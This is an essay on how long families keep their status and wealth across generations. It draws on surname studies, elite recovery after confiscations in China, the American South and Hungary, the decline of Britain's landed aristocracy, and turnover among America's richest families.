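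Surname estimates also depend heavily on whether the parents in the data are the actual parents of the children in it. Santavirta and Stuhler (2024), in *Name-Based Estimators of Intergenerational Mobility*, compared the main methods using Finnish records and American census data. If the parents merely share a surname with the children, the average for a few of them is a noisy measure of the real parents' status, which pushes the estimate towards zero. If they are the real parents, the estimate moves towards the direct parent–child figure. The Florentine data mix the two, and Barone and Mocetti accept that the direction of the bias is unclear. They note, however, that Chetty and colleagues found almost no upward bias for surnames with at most 100 holders, and 80% of the surnames in Florence have fewer than 100.

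Clark's later English study compares individual relatives rather than surname averages. It links 422,374 people through family trees, most of them compiled by members of the Guild of One-Name Studies, a society of amateur genealogists. These members try to include every holder of a rare surname, so the records also cover less successful relatives. House values today have a correlation of 0.34 between siblings, 0.21 between first cousins and 0.08 between fourth cousins, whose common ancestor was born around 1804 on average. Each degree of cousinhood adds two steps between relatives, one on each side of the family tree, so a persistence rate of 0.79 predicts that the correlation will fall to about 62% (0.79 squared) of its previous value with each degree.

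This evidence makes it harder to dismiss high persistence as a product of averaging, but it does not settle whether one underlying status or several separate influences are responsible. If one underlying status is responsible, correlations should fall by the same proportion at each step from siblings to more distant cousins. In Clark's house values, the proportional fall gets smaller, with the first-cousin correlation at 63% of the sibling correlation and the fourth-cousin correlation at 78% of the third-cousin correlation. Del Pizzo and colleagues' account predicts this pattern, but the proportional fall gets larger for the occupations of men born in 1780–1859.

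Dutch records with direct family links also show more persistence than a simple parent-to-child model predicts. In *Beyond the Parental Generation*, a study of men who married between 1854 and 1922, the correlation in occupational status was 0.50 between brothers and 0.32 between cousins. If only parents mattered, a correlation of 0.50 between brothers would imply about 0.24 between cousins.

Surnames follow the male line, so surname studies miss daughters' descendants and any property the daughters took with them. This may not matter much for education or occupation, since *Matriline versus Patriline*, using English family trees of 426,552 people, finds that mothers and fathers predict most outcomes equally well. Wealth is the exception, since Clark found that a paternal grandfather's wealth predicted a grandson's wealth about three times as strongly as a maternal grandfather's did. Surname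 studies therefore probably overstate how well wealth persists among all of a rich person's descendants.

Probate records may err in the other direction, because they leave out lifetime gifts and wealth that families hid. Cummins's *The hidden wealth of English dynasties, 1892–2016* (2022) examines this hidden wealth. If rich families hide a larger fraction of their wealth than others do, they have lost less of their share than probate records suggest.

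### What passes from parents to children

The cause of a family's lasting advantage affects whether other families can copy it. Outsiders who learn how successful parents educate their children can do the same, though it may take money or effort. Inherited property is harder to match, and families can't copy another family's genes, although they can bring them in through marriage. Surname data measure how long an advantage lasts but don't show which of these causes produced it.

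Clark favours a largely genetic explanation. He uses formulas that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1918 for traits shaped by the combined small effects of many genes. If m is the correlation between spouses in the relevant genes, the resemblance between relatives is multiplied by (1 + m)/2 at each step. A persistence rate of 0.79 requires m to be about 0.57, so spouses would have to be genetically very similar in whatever affects status. Clark argues that they are, citing a study of British couples that estimated a correlation of 0.65 between spouses at genetic sites associated with education.

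Clark also tested whether a father's presence mattered. Sons whose fathers died during their childhood resembled their fathers in occupation and education slightly less than other sons did, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Clark takes this as a sign that genes matter more than upbringing, and he interprets the equal influence of mothers and fathers the same way. But a dead father can still leave his son money, a house and useful relatives, so the test does not isolate genes. Clark says that his data cannot prove genetic transmission, only that status is passed on in the same pattern as genes would produce.

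Benning, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics*, reanalysed Clark's data and argue that the pattern provides no evidence about genes. Fisher's formulas apply to genes only if relatives share no other influences on the trait. But close relatives have more similar family wealth than distant ones, and wealth can buy schooling, housing and contacts. Across types of relative, similarity in the fathers' wealth had a correlation of 0.91 with similarity in occupational status. The parameter that Clark reads as the effect of genes therefore combines everything that families pass on. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* similarly objects that his model leaves out cultural transmission.

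Benning and colleagues also dispute the claim that mobility has not changed. They note that in Clark's data on the occupations of men born in 1780–1859, the 17,382 pairs of fourth cousins include only 1,878 different people. When they used one pair per surname, the correlations between distant cousins were much higher. That would mean resemblance fades more slowly than Clark estimated as relatives become more distant, but it makes his close fit to Fisher's formulas less convincing.

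They also found that the correlations between parents and children generally fell over time. In Clark's own tables, the correlation for higher education fell from 0.54 for men born in 1780–1859 to 0.37 for those born in 1860–1919. In his model, this can happen while the persistence rate stays the same, if education has become a less reliable sign of a family's underlying status. But a family's influence depends on the wealth and positions it has. If these have become less closely tied to underlying status, a family at the top is more likely to lose them within a generation, even if its descendants remain slightly above average for centuries.

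## Whether elites recover after losing their property

Surname data don't show whether a family stays near the top because of its property or because of the schooling, habits, contacts and genes that come with it. Confiscation offers a rough test because it takes the property but leaves much of the rest. If property alone kept the family near the top, its descendants should do no better than anyone else's after the confiscation.

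The test separates the persistence of assets from the persistence of capability. A family's assets persist if it still owns land, firms or other sources of income. Its capability persists if its members remain unusually good at gaining income or status, whether because of their skills, attitudes or connections.

### China's landlords and rich peasants

During the land reform of the late 1940s and early 1950s, Chinese Communist officials gave rural families class labels such as "landlord", "rich peasant" and "poor peasant", and redistributed land from families at the top of this scale to those at the bottom. During the Cultural Revolution of 1966–1976, universities stopped admitting students by examination, and people with bad class labels faced discrimination in schools and jobs.

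*Persistence through Revolutions* (Alesina, Seror and colleagues, 2020) uses archival records and modern census and household survey data to compare people whose grandparents belonged to China's pre-revolutionary elite with people whose grandparents did not. The revolutions leveled the population economically in the short run, and the elite's advantage shrank greatly in the parents' generation. It reappeared in the next generation, after market reforms began in 1978. The grandchildren of the old elite now earn about 16% more than other people and have about 11% more years of schooling.

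The grandchildren also object less to inequality, are keener on markets and education, and are more likely to think that hard work brings success. Alesina and colleagues treat these values as something the families passed on. But people may come to like markets because they earn more, so the attitudes could be partly a result of the recovery.

*Surnames and Distinction* (Sutter 2026), a presentation on why elites persist, emphasises "informal" human capital in the Chinese case, meaning what families teach outside school. This helps explain the timing, because officials could close a university or keep a landlord's son out of it, but they had much less control over what he learned at home and later taught his own children.

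### Slaveholding families after emancipation

Emancipation freed about four million people in the United States and gave their former owners almost no compensation. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white Southern households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different amounts of that wealth in slaves. Those that owned more slaves had lost substantially more by 1870. According to Bunk's *White Americans' Hold on Wealth Is Old, Deep, and Nearly Unshakeable*, a press account of the research, the large slaveholding families lost 38% of their wealth at the median and 75% among the wealthiest.

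The sons had almost closed the gap by 1900, and the grandsons had closed it by 1940. Earlier versions of the research made stronger claims. In their working paper, Ager and colleagues reported that the grandsons had overtaken their counterparts in education and occupation, and a discussion paper with the same title, *The intergenerational effects of a large wealth shock*, dated the sons' recovery to 1880. It is safer to conclude that the gap closed within two generations.

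A family that catches up with equally rich planters who lost less has not necessarily kept its place in the national ranking. Suppose two planters each had $100,000 in 1860, one with $80,000 in slaves and $20,000 in land, the other with the reverse. If land kept its value, emancipation would leave them with $20,000 and $80,000. Equality between their grandsons in 1940 would mean that the first planter's extra loss had no lasting effect. Both families could still have fallen behind the heirs of a Northern manufacturer and a long way down the national ranking.

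Even so, the gap closed quickly. The first planter in the example has a quarter of the second's wealth. At a persistence rate of 0.70 per generation, the low end of the range that Sutter gives for Clark and Cummins's model of wealth at death, the first planter's grandson would still have had only about half as much as the second's grandson. The census stopped asking about wealth after 1870, so Ager and colleagues had to rely on indirect signs of the sons' wealth. The families may therefore have recovered their incomes and occupations sooner than their fortunes.

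Ager and colleagues suggest that social ties helped slaveholding families recover. The sons of slaveholders married into other former slaveholding families. In the discussion paper, Ager and colleagues add that the sons moved into white-collar work and had connections that helped them find jobs and credit. They found less evidence that entrepreneurship and skills passed from father to son. In the working paper, they concluded that networks facilitated the recovery, but in the published article they conclude only that marriage and elite connections may have helped.

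These families had advantages that China's landlords lacked. Most planters kept their land, and white Southerners regained control of their state governments within about twelve years of the war. The Southern case therefore tests what happens when an elite loses one large asset but soon lives under governments that favor it again.

### Hungary under communism and after

Hungary's new rulers broke up the great estates in 1945 and nationalised most industry over the next few years. In *Social Mobility and Political Regimes* (2021), Bukowski, Clark and colleagues used surnames to track upper-class and lower-class families. They compared mobility in the communist People's Republic, from 1949 to 1989, with mobility in the market democracy that followed, up to 2017.

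Bukowski and colleagues estimate that the underlying correlation in status between generations was between 0.6 and 0.8, and that mobility was the same under both regimes. The communist government openly aimed to favour the working class, but Clark and Cummins found a similar correlation in modern England, which had no communist revolution. Over the roughly two generations from 1949 to 2017, a correlation in this range would leave a family with 36% to 64% of its original distance from the average.

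The descendants of Hungary's 18th-century nobility were still significantly privileged in 1949 and later. By contrast, Bukowski and colleagues found that the political elite changed quickly and sharply during the transition from communism, although mobility in the wider society did not measurably change. A new regime can replace officeholders in a few months, much faster than it can replace the families that produce an unusual number of graduates.

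The Hungarian study provides less evidence about recovery than the other two. It measures how fast an advantage faded from 1949 onwards, after the estates had gone, and does not compare families that lost more with similar families that lost less. Its results would look much the same whether a noble family lost only its land or fell sharply in 1945 and then drifted slowly towards the average from its new, lower position.

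### Two Soviet cases

Sutter also describes work by Eeckhout (2023) on the military, political and economic elites of tsarist Russia. After losing their property, these families moved into occupations that required a lot of education, and they rebounded after the Soviet Union ended. As in China, families kept their position through education during the decades when they could not keep it through property.

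*Economic persistence despite adverse policies* compares the well-being of Kyrgyz households in the 2010s with the average wealth of their ancestors' tribes in the early 20th century, before Soviet collectivisation. The two are strongly correlated, whether well-being is measured by income, spending or assets. The correlation remains after adjusting for where the households live, which matters because location is one of the longest-lasting influences on income. But a tribe's average wealth can persist while families within it rise and fall, so the result is better evidence about groups than about individual families.

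### Recovering a rank without recovering a share

An income 16% above average is a small part of the advantage landlords once had. Suppose that 5% of families owned 30% of the land in a district before a revolution, six times the district average per family. If their descendants still make up 5% of families and earn 16% more than everyone else, they receive a little under 6% of the district's income. They have recovered in that they are above average again, but their share of income is only about a fifth of their ancestors' share of land. The two measures differ, and some descendants may have built up more wealth than their incomes suggest, but a 16% advantage is far too small to restore the old share.

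The same caution applies to schooling. Eleven per cent more schooling is roughly one extra year for someone who would otherwise have had nine. That may move a person up several places in a ranking of a hundred, but no amount of schooling gives someone control of a third of the district's land.

Killing and emigration can also make recovery look easier than it was. Land reform in China killed a great many landlords, and others fled to Taiwan or Hong Kong. A survey of people living in China today can include only the grandchildren of those who survived and stayed, and the families with the worst losses may have no descendants in it.

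In the example above, suppose that a fifth of the elite families disappear and the rest earn 16% more than other people. The group as a whole then gets about 4.7% of the district's income, less than the 5% it would have received if every family had survived and earned the average. A researcher who compares survivors with other people would report a recovery, even though the group's share had not recovered.

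The bias can also run the other way. Emigrants often have more money, education and foreign contacts than those who stay, in which case data on the remaining families understate how well the old elite's capability survived. About 200,000 people left Hungary after the failed uprising of 1956, so surname averages for those who stayed may be too low.

Deaths and departures are less of a problem for the Southern comparison, because both groups of white families went through the same war and both could move away. They distort the result only if they were more common, or happened to different sorts of people, among those who had held more of their wealth in slaves. They do still affect the group's share of the national total.

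### What confiscation leaves behind

Following the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, Sutter suggests that financial, social and cultural capital can partly replace one another. Social capital means useful contacts, and cultural capital includes education and manners. A family that loses its land may put more effort into schooling or use its contacts to get back into business. In his model, a family's total capital is the sum of these forms and moves towards the average with a persistence rate of about 0.70 to 0.75.

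The model can explain why a dispossessed family remains above average, but it doesn't easily explain a complete recovery. Suppose a family has 6 units of financial capital, 2 of social and 2 of cultural, in a society where the average total is 2. Without confiscation, a persistence rate of 0.7 gives the next generation an expected total of 7.6. If the state takes the financial capital, the family has 4 units left and its children can expect 3.4. Converting social capital into financial capital changes the mix but doesn't restore the total.

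Clark and Cummins's model instead predicts that children whose parents lost their property to confiscation should do as well as the children of similar families who lost nothing. In the model, children inherit their parents' underlying status but not their luck. Confiscation is very bad luck, so it ruins the parents without changing the status they pass on. The near-complete recovery of the slaveholders' sons fits this prediction better, unless slaves were a much smaller part of these families' total capital than the size of their losses suggests.

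Neither model specifies what underlying status consists of. Confiscation rules out property as the explanation for a recovery, but genes, upbringing and family connections all survive it, so their effects can't be separated. The evidence on how status persists also differs between countries, with teaching at home prominent in China and marriage and contacts prominent in the American South. This difference may reflect what each regime left alone. Connections were dangerous to a Chinese landlord during the Cultural Revolution but still useful to a Southern planter in 1870.

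Whatever the mixture, other families could not easily copy it. Land reform took land from landlords and gave it to poor peasants, which is about as close as history comes to giving rivals the same starting assets. Yet the landlords' grandchildren were ahead again. A poor family can learn from a rich one that schooling is worthwhile, but it may take a generation or more to acquire the habits and knowledge that help children do well at school.

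Marriage networks are even harder to copy. A poor white farmer's son could see that marrying into a planter family was a good way to get credit, but the planter could refuse him. Southern law barred freed people from such marriages, and most had neither land nor access to ordinary credit. They could legally own a business but lacked the network that helped a former slaveholder's son start one. Taylor's worry about copying applies most plainly here, because the strategy worked only for people who already belonged to the group.

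Skills and contacts give their owner much less than a fortune does, even when rivals cannot copy them. Each generation has to rebuild them, and one person has only so many hours to use them, whereas wealth can grow without limit and one heir can control all of it. Skills and contacts can keep a family above average through a revolution, but the family has to turn them back into property to regain a large share of national wealth.

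## The relative decline of Britain's landed aristocracy

Britain's landed aristocracy kept its estates through the Industrial Revolution but lost its lead over other rich families. A duke could legally build a cotton mill or buy railway shares, and he had more wealth than almost anyone else. The British case is therefore a fairly direct test of whether a rich group will copy a new strategy that is open to it.

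### A fifth of the land

In 1873 officials compiled the Return of Owners of Land, the first full survey of British landownership since the Domesday Book. The governing landowners wanted it to rebut the complaint that a few families monopolised the land, but the figures mostly supported the complaint. *England's Land-Owners*, an 1886 newspaper article in the Papers Past archive, reported that fewer than 600 peers owned 14 million of 72 million acres, and that 7,400 people owned half the land in a country of 35 million. (The article says "England", but the acreage fits the whole United Kingdom.) The peers' land was worth £400 million and brought in £13.2 million a year, an average of at least £22,000 per peer. Both the value and the income were about a fifth of the national total.

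The landowners also ran the state. Hereditary peers sat in the House of Lords by right, and landowners and their relatives held most seats in the House of Commons until late in the century. Nairn's *Landed England* describes a middle class that accepted the landowners' political and social leadership as a condition of its own existence.

A fifth of the land was worth much less than a fifth of national wealth, and the gap widened as the economy grew. If land makes up 40% of national wealth, a fifth of the land is 8% of the total. If railways, factories, houses and foreign bonds then accumulate until land makes up only 10%, that share falls to 2% without the owners selling any land.

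Lists of landowners missed much of this new wealth. John Bateman, who compiled *The Great Landowners* from the Return, left out estates below 3,000 acres. In his preface, reprinted in Preston History's *Bateman's Great Landowners*, he wrote that Lancashire alone had 142 people whose few acres had an annual value of £3,000 or more. He presumed that most were mill-owners.

### Falling prices, death duties and land sales

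Farmland prices rose over the first three quarters of the nineteenth century, so landowners could grow richer without changing what they did. Then cheap American wheat, foreign wool and refrigerated food reached Britain. The historian F. M. L. Thompson found that many landowners' farm incomes fell steeply in the 15 or 20 years after 1878, sometimes by half. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) uses a series in which the real price of farmland fell by almost two thirds between the late 1800s and the early 1900s.

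In 1894 the government introduced estate duty, a tax on property at death, with a top rate of 8% on estates over £1 million. The top rate rose from 20% to 40% in 1920, reached 65% by 1941 and peaked at 80% after the Second World War. If an estate passes to a new owner every 30 years, a tax of 8% takes about 0.3% of its capital a year, a tax of 40% about 1.7%, and a tax of 80% a little over 5%. The peers' land in the 1886 figures yielded 3.3% a year. At the 80% rate, an estate would have lost value even if its owner saved all the rent, unless the price of the land rose. These estimates apply only to very large estates whose owners paid in full, and many owners gave property away before they died or put it in trusts.

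Landowners also began to sell land. In *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935*, Rothery gives the usual estimate that about 6 million acres changed hands between 1910 and 1921, and that tenant farmers bought most of the gentry estates sold. He notes that the historians John Beckett and Michael Turner have challenged this account. Thompson's better-known claim is that a quarter of England changed hands within a few years of the First World War, but 6 million acres is closer to a fifth.

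Landowners could sell land without losing wealth. By Thompson's figures, land yielded about 3% in the 1920s and securities yielded 7% or 8%, so an owner who sold £100,000 of land and bought securities could raise his annual income from £3,000 to £7,000 or more. The sales reduced landowners' share of the land and their hold over tenants, but the effect on their share of national wealth depended on what they did with the proceeds.

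### When the decline began

The historian W. D. Rubinstein used probate records to identify Britain's richest people. The London Review of Books' *Golden Dolly* describes one of his lists, which names 881 people who died between 1809 and 1839 and left at least £100,000 in personal assets. Nine of them were millionaires. Personal assets exclude land, so a man with 50,000 acres and little cash might not appear. Rubinstein therefore used the rents in Bateman's book to estimate the value of the greatest estates separately. By his count, landowners made up most of the very richest people in Britain until about 1880 and a minority afterwards.

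This loss of rank happened partly because businessmen and financiers overtook the landowners, and it does not show how much poorer the landowners themselves became. Bond and Morton tried to measure that in an earlier article, *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), using all the available probate grants for hereditary peers. They found that peers' average wealth did not decline in real or relative terms during the agricultural depression, and that serious decline began only with the Second World War. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, the average peer left over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War, and nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis.

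In real terms, recent peers have been about a quarter poorer than their Edwardian predecessors. Their relative loss is much greater because the rest of the population became richer. If prices rise a hundredfold over a century and nominal GDP per head rises six-hundredfold, an estate of £100,000 at the start has the same purchasing power as £10 million at the end, but it would take £60 million to be as large relative to GDP per head. An heir with £15 million would be 50% richer than his ancestor in real terms, but his estate would be only a quarter as large relative to GDP per head.

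Bond and Morton (2024) found that among peers who inherited their titles from 1920 onwards, the average estate dropped by nearly £10 million after adjusting for prices, and by just over £57 million after adjusting for GDP per head. They attribute the drop to the doubling of the top rate of estate duty in 1920, which reduced what later heirs received. But later heirs usually also died later, when rates were even higher, so the tax on their inheritance isn't the only possible cause.

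Since the 1980s, peers' wealth has recovered to Victorian levels in real terms but not in relative terms, and only the richest peers shared in the latest part of the recovery. The average is also erratic because Bond and Morton have only about 19 estates a year, so one huge fortune can change it greatly. It was £1.5 million in 1971 and £70.5 million in 2016.

From the 1880s, governments gave peerages to businessmen who were much richer than the old landed peers. Their fortunes also helped keep up the peerage's average wealth for a time, hiding the landed peers' decline between the wars. The wealth gap between old and new peers later disappeared.

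Bond and Morton's second study puts the turning point somewhat earlier than the first, among peers who inherited from about 1922 and died from about 1935. It also finds no effect from the agricultural depression, but this evidence is weakened because both studies leave out settled land, which the current owner could not freely dispose of under the family's legal arrangements. Rothery could compare settled and unsettled wealth for 12 gentry landowners who died between 1926 and 1935, and 82% of their combined wealth was settled. If a family had £82,000 in settled land and £18,000 in personal assets, a halving of land prices would cut its total wealth by 41% and leave the probate figure unchanged. Bond and Morton reply that an estate's income eventually becomes personal wealth. In that case, twenty years of low rents should have reduced the probate figures, so peers probably did have other income.

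Families hid some of their wealth from probate, but this explains only part of the later decline. Cummins estimates that the top 1% hid about 35% of their wealth at inheritance after 1920. If the average post-war peer hid the same share, he had about £7.7 million rather than £5 million, still far below the £20 million of a few decades earlier.

Other rich people also became relatively poorer. The richest 1% owned about 70% of Britain's wealth at the end of the nineteenth century and less than 20% in the early 1980s. Bond and Morton conclude that the peers' wealth declined because they were rich, not because of anything peculiar to an aristocracy. Yet in one of their models, a 1% fall in the top share goes with a fall of about 1.66% in a peer's wealth relative to GDP per head. At that rate, a 71% fall in the top share, from 70% to 20%, would go with an 87% fall in peers' relative wealth. The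 average peer nevertheless remained several times richer than the average member of the top 1% in most years. A few enormous fortunes raise that average, while the model gives more weight to the typical peer.

These measurements help settle a dispute among historians. David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) portrays a class failing and fragmenting from the late 1870s to the late 1930s. Other historians stress survival. Beckett reported that half of the large landowners in 1980 still held all or a substantial part of the core estate their families had owned a century before, and Cannadine accepts that a few grandees remained extraordinarily rich in the 1970s. But a family could keep its house, its core estate and a place in the top 1% while losing most of its share of national wealth, so much of the evidence for survival is compatible with a steep relative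 decline. Cannadine seems wrong mainly about the timing, at least for personal fortunes.

### Why more landowners did not become industrialists

Many landowners could not legally sell their estates to fund better investments. Under a strict settlement, the head of the family held the land only for life. The deed reserved it for his eldest son, a restriction called an entail, and required the estate to provide incomes for widows and lump sums for younger children. When the heir came of age, father and son usually signed a new settlement that bound the next generation. This kept heirs from gambling the estate away, but it also kept them from selling land to build an ironworks.

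The Settled Land Acts of 1882 and 1890 let the holder of a settled estate sell the land and choose what to buy instead, although the proceeds stayed in the settlement. Land prices were already falling by then. The earlier restrictions can explain why landowners were slow to move out of land before 1882, but not why the largest sales came some 30 years later. The restrictions also didn't bind everyone, since many gentry estates, especially those under 6,000 acres, were probably never in settlement or had left it before the depression.

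Debts and family charges made falling rents hit landowners' incomes harder. If an estate collects £10,000 a year in rent and owes £5,000 a year to lenders and relatives, a 30% fall in rents cuts the owner's income from £5,000 to £2,000, a drop of 60%, just when he needs money to invest elsewhere. Beckett found that many landowners borrowed and struggled to make ends meet, but few went bankrupt.

Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, propose that the obstacle lay in what landowners taught their children. In their model, parents can make a child more patient or give it a greater taste for leisure, and they choose whatever will make the child's life go best. Suppose that a craftsman's son expects to earn 10 in his youth and 100 later, while a landowner's son will receive 55 in each period. Raising the weight that each son gives to later life from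 0.5 to 0.8 adds 30 to the value of the craftsman's son's life, but only 16.5 to that of the landowner's son. Craftsmen and merchants therefore have more reason to teach patience. They also teach hard work, because their children will live by it. Landowners' children will have more free time, so their parents teach them to enjoy pursuits such as music and fox hunting.

Over generations the classes become different even if they began alike, and the difference becomes decisive when industry starts to reward hard work and patience. Differences in patience arise only where families cannot easily borrow, because a craftsman's son who could spend his later earnings early would have no special need for patience.

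The model explains why many of Britain's industrialists came from the middle classes. This is difficult to explain with other models, because when credit is scarce, the rich should be the first to profit from a new investment, as only they can pay for it. The model also predicts that industrial families will eventually lose their founders' habits, because the heirs can live on the profits. Doepke and Zilibotti call this the "Buddenbrooks" effect, after Thomas Mann's novel about a declining merchant family. The convergence of business peers with landed peers fits this prediction, but war and taxes, Bond and Morton's preferred explanation, would have had the same result. The model less easily explains peers and gentry whose personal fortunes held up until the First World War, since an impatient class should already have been falling behind.

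Allen (2009) argues that the aristocrats' strange way of life made them easier to trust in office. Between about 1550 and 1880 they held offices whose work the Crown could not easily check, and an official is easier to trust if he has a lot to lose. Allen calls what he stands to lose "hostage capital". *Aristocracy and Hostage Capital* (Panickssery) describes how aristocrats built it up by avoiding commercial training, marrying outside the merchant and professional classes, and relying on friendships made at a few schools. An aristocrat caught being dishonest would lose his friends and offices and have no trade to fall back on. A rich merchant therefore had to choose between staying in business and joining the aristocracy, which meant building a country seat and accepting legal restrictions on his land. If he joined, he could hope to earn his money back through lucrative appointments.

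Allen argues that land and status were a good investment for as long as the offices paid. But an asset works as a hostage only if its owner cannot easily move it, so the features that earned aristocrats their appointments also made it harder for them to become industrialists. When the appointments stopped paying, aristocrats were left with assets and skills that suited little else. The theory explains many odd customs, including strict settlement, but that is not strong evidence for it, because it was largely designed to explain them.

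### Landowners who did adapt

Some landowners owned what the new economy needed. The Marquesses of Bute built docks at Cardiff to ship coal from south Wales, the Londonderrys built a harbour at Seaham for their Durham coal, and the Grosvenors, later Dukes of Westminster, developed Mayfair and Belgravia in London. Other landowners could not copy these strategies, for the reason that troubled Taylor.

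Gentry who owned only wheat land could still buy shares, and many apparently did. Rothery studied 250 landowners from 124 gentry families in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire who died between 1870 and 1935. They left over £19 million in unsettled wealth, or about £78,000 each. The average held up through the agricultural depression and rose sharply for those who died between 1910 and 1919, when land sales were heavy. Rothery attributes this to investments outside agriculture and describes one Devon family, the Strodes of Plympton, who turned land into liquid investments at the end of the First World War. All 124 families already owned land in 1873, so the result can't be explained by newly rich families joining the group, as part of the peerage's can.

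Rothery's totals may not describe the typical squire, because ten men left 38% of the money. They are also not adjusted for inflation or compared with the wealth of other rich people. They are therefore evidence that the gentry stayed wealthy, but not that it kept its share.

Founding a successful company could earn far more than buying shares, but most founders failed. The old landed families therefore had no safe way to match the successful founders. Living in a great house also used up much of the income they would have had to save to keep their share of wealth.

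### The loss of political power

Landowners could also use the state to protect their share, as they did with the Corn Laws, which kept up rents by taxing imported grain. *Lobbying for Industrialization* (Veselov and Yarkin, 2024) describes how opponents of the laws fought back with petitions. Between 1839 and 1846, Parliament received more than 33,000 petitions about the Corn Laws, with over 8 million signatures. Petitions for repeal came from industrial areas such as Lancashire, and those against it from farming areas such as Lincolnshire.

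Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846. According to a 1963 book review in The Spectator, repeal even benefited the landed interest in the short run. It hurt landowners a generation later, when grain prices fell and they no longer had a tariff to protect them.

In Veselov and Yarkin's model, landowners resist industrial policies less as they acquire more capital. This may help explain why Britain's aristocrats did not fight harder to get their protection back. Bond and Morton contrast them with the Junkers, the Prussian landed nobility, whose fortunes depended more on agriculture and who used the German state to defend it.

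The Reform Acts of 1867 and 1884 gave the vote to many more men. In 1909 the House of Lords rejected a budget that raised taxes on the rich and on land, and in 1911 Parliament took away the Lords' power to block such measures. The high death duties followed. Better investments could have protected a landowner from falling rents but not from a tax on the whole estate, and the industrialists whose strategies landowners might have copied paid the same taxes. In Taylor's terms, the landowners were now outsiders facing a majority that could act together.

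## New technologies and the turnover of the largest fortunes

When industrialists and financiers overtook Britain's landowners, the richest 1% still owned most of the country's wealth. In the United States since the 1980s, newcomers have likewise replaced most of the richest people, while the richest as a group have pulled further ahead. The evidence comes mainly from *Forbes* magazine, which has listed the 400 richest Americans every year since 1982. Zheng (2019), in *Wealth Shares in the Long Run*, estimates that the combined wealth of those on the list rose from roughly $100 billion in 1982 to $3 trillion in 2018, much faster than American household wealth in general.

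### Incumbents and newcomers

Gomez (2016), in *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality*, devised a way to measure how much of a rise in top wealth inequality comes from newcomers. He compares the top group at the start and end of a period. The *within term* is the growth of the original members' wealth relative to total wealth, including members who drop out along the way. The *displacement term* is the newcomers' final wealth minus the final wealth of the people they replaced, divided by the group's original wealth. A small *demography term* covers deaths, inheritance and population growth.

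Suppose a country's total wealth is 1,000 and its three richest families own 100, 60 and 40, or 20% of the total. Some years later the total is still 1,000. The first family has 110, the second has 70 and the third has fallen to 20, while a newcomer has risen from 10 to 60. The original three still own 200 between them, so the within term is zero. But the three richest families, which now include the newcomer, own 240, or 24% of the total, and the whole increase is due to displacement.

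The displacement term can't be negative, because a family leaves the top group only when someone richer takes its place. Luck alone is enough to produce it. If luck follows the bell curve that makes wealth concentrate when everyone has the same strategy, then

displacement per year = ½ × (ζ − 1) × ν²,

where ν is the standard deviation of rich households' yearly wealth growth, leaving out gains and losses that they all share. The number ζ describes how quickly fortunes become rarer as they get larger. If ζ is 1.5, fortunes above $4 billion are one eighth as common as fortunes above $1 billion, since 4 to the power 1.5 is 8. A lower ζ means a more unequal top, where newcomers have further to climb.

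The wealth share of the richest Americans grew by 3.9% a year between 1983 and 2017. Displacement, the replacement of top fortunes by faster-growing ones, contributed 2.3 points of this, more than half. The growth of existing top fortunes relative to average wealth (the "within" term) contributed 1.9 points, and demography subtracted 0.3. Gomez also measured the Pareto exponent of the wealth distribution (ζ) at about 1.5 and the standard deviation of wealth growth among the richest (ν) at about 27%, which together imply displacement of about 2% a year, close to the actual figure. The published version, *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez, 2023), renames displacement the "between" term and puts its contribution at half.

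Displacement weakened from 3.2% a year in the 1980s to 1.5% in the 2010s. About half of the fall came from smaller differences in luck, as ν dropped from 28% to 23%, and the other half came from growing inequality at the top, which made the remaining incumbents harder to overtake. Fernholz and Hagler found the same trend among the 200 richest families. The correlation between families' ranks five years apart rose from about 0.55 in the late 1980s to more than 0.7 after 2010, and fewer new families entered the top 50 and top 100. They caution that the *Forbes* list may have become more static partly because the magazine got better at finding and tracking rich people.

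Even a correlation of 0.7 allows a lot of movement. If it applied afresh every five years, the correlation after 20 years would be about 0.24. *Wealth rheology* (2021) followed individuals on lists of the 100 richest people in Poland, Germany, the United States and the world, and found that rank correlations fell to about zero within roughly 20 years. Families hold their ranks longer than individuals do, since an heir can take a dead parent's place.

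These results describe only the 400 richest American households, which owned almost 3% of the country's wealth in 2017, whereas the top 1% owned about a third. *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution* (2022) found that average wealth in the top 1%, after inflation, shrank by 0.8% a year in an earlier period and grew by 4.2% a year in a later one. Most of the change came from faster average growth among people already at that level of wealth, so newcomers probably matter less for the top 1% than for the top 400.

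### Following the same families

Gomez calculates the within term one year at a time, for whoever is on the list that year, and then chains the years together, so it doesn't measure the growth of any fixed set of families. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, joined the list in 2008. His wealth on arrival counts towards displacement, but its later growth counts towards the within term, as an incumbent's would.

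Zheng instead fixed the set of families at the start and followed them all, including those that dropped off the list. Between 1986 and 2018, the wealth of the 1986 families grew by 6.3% a year, while total household wealth grew by 5.7%. That difference alone would have raised the list's share of national wealth from 0.9% to 1.1%. The share actually reached 2.8%, so newcomers accounted for more than 80% of the rise. For the period since 2006, Zheng estimates that newcomers accounted for about half of the rise, which is much closer to Gomez's estimate.

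The two estimates diverge over long periods because new members' fortunes grow faster than those of established members. Gomez's method includes the fast growth of recent arrivals' fortunes in each year's within term, which raises it, while Zheng's permanently counts everyone who arrived after 1986 as a newcomer. Zheng's method is better for judging whether a particular group kept its share, but it depends on some rough guesses. When he could find no estimate of a family's wealth, he assumed that it had changed in proportion to the value of the family's homes. This would greatly overstate the wealth of a family that lost its company but kept its houses.

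According to Zheng's figures, the richest families of 1986 lost most of their places on the list, but their combined share of national wealth rose slightly. The gains were very uneven, since only about a fifth of the families on the 1982 list had a member on it in 2018. Some of the winners, including Walmart's founder Sam Walton, were still building their companies in 1986, so the result is weak evidence that inherited wealth can hold its share once a founder has gone.

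### How fast old fortunes fade

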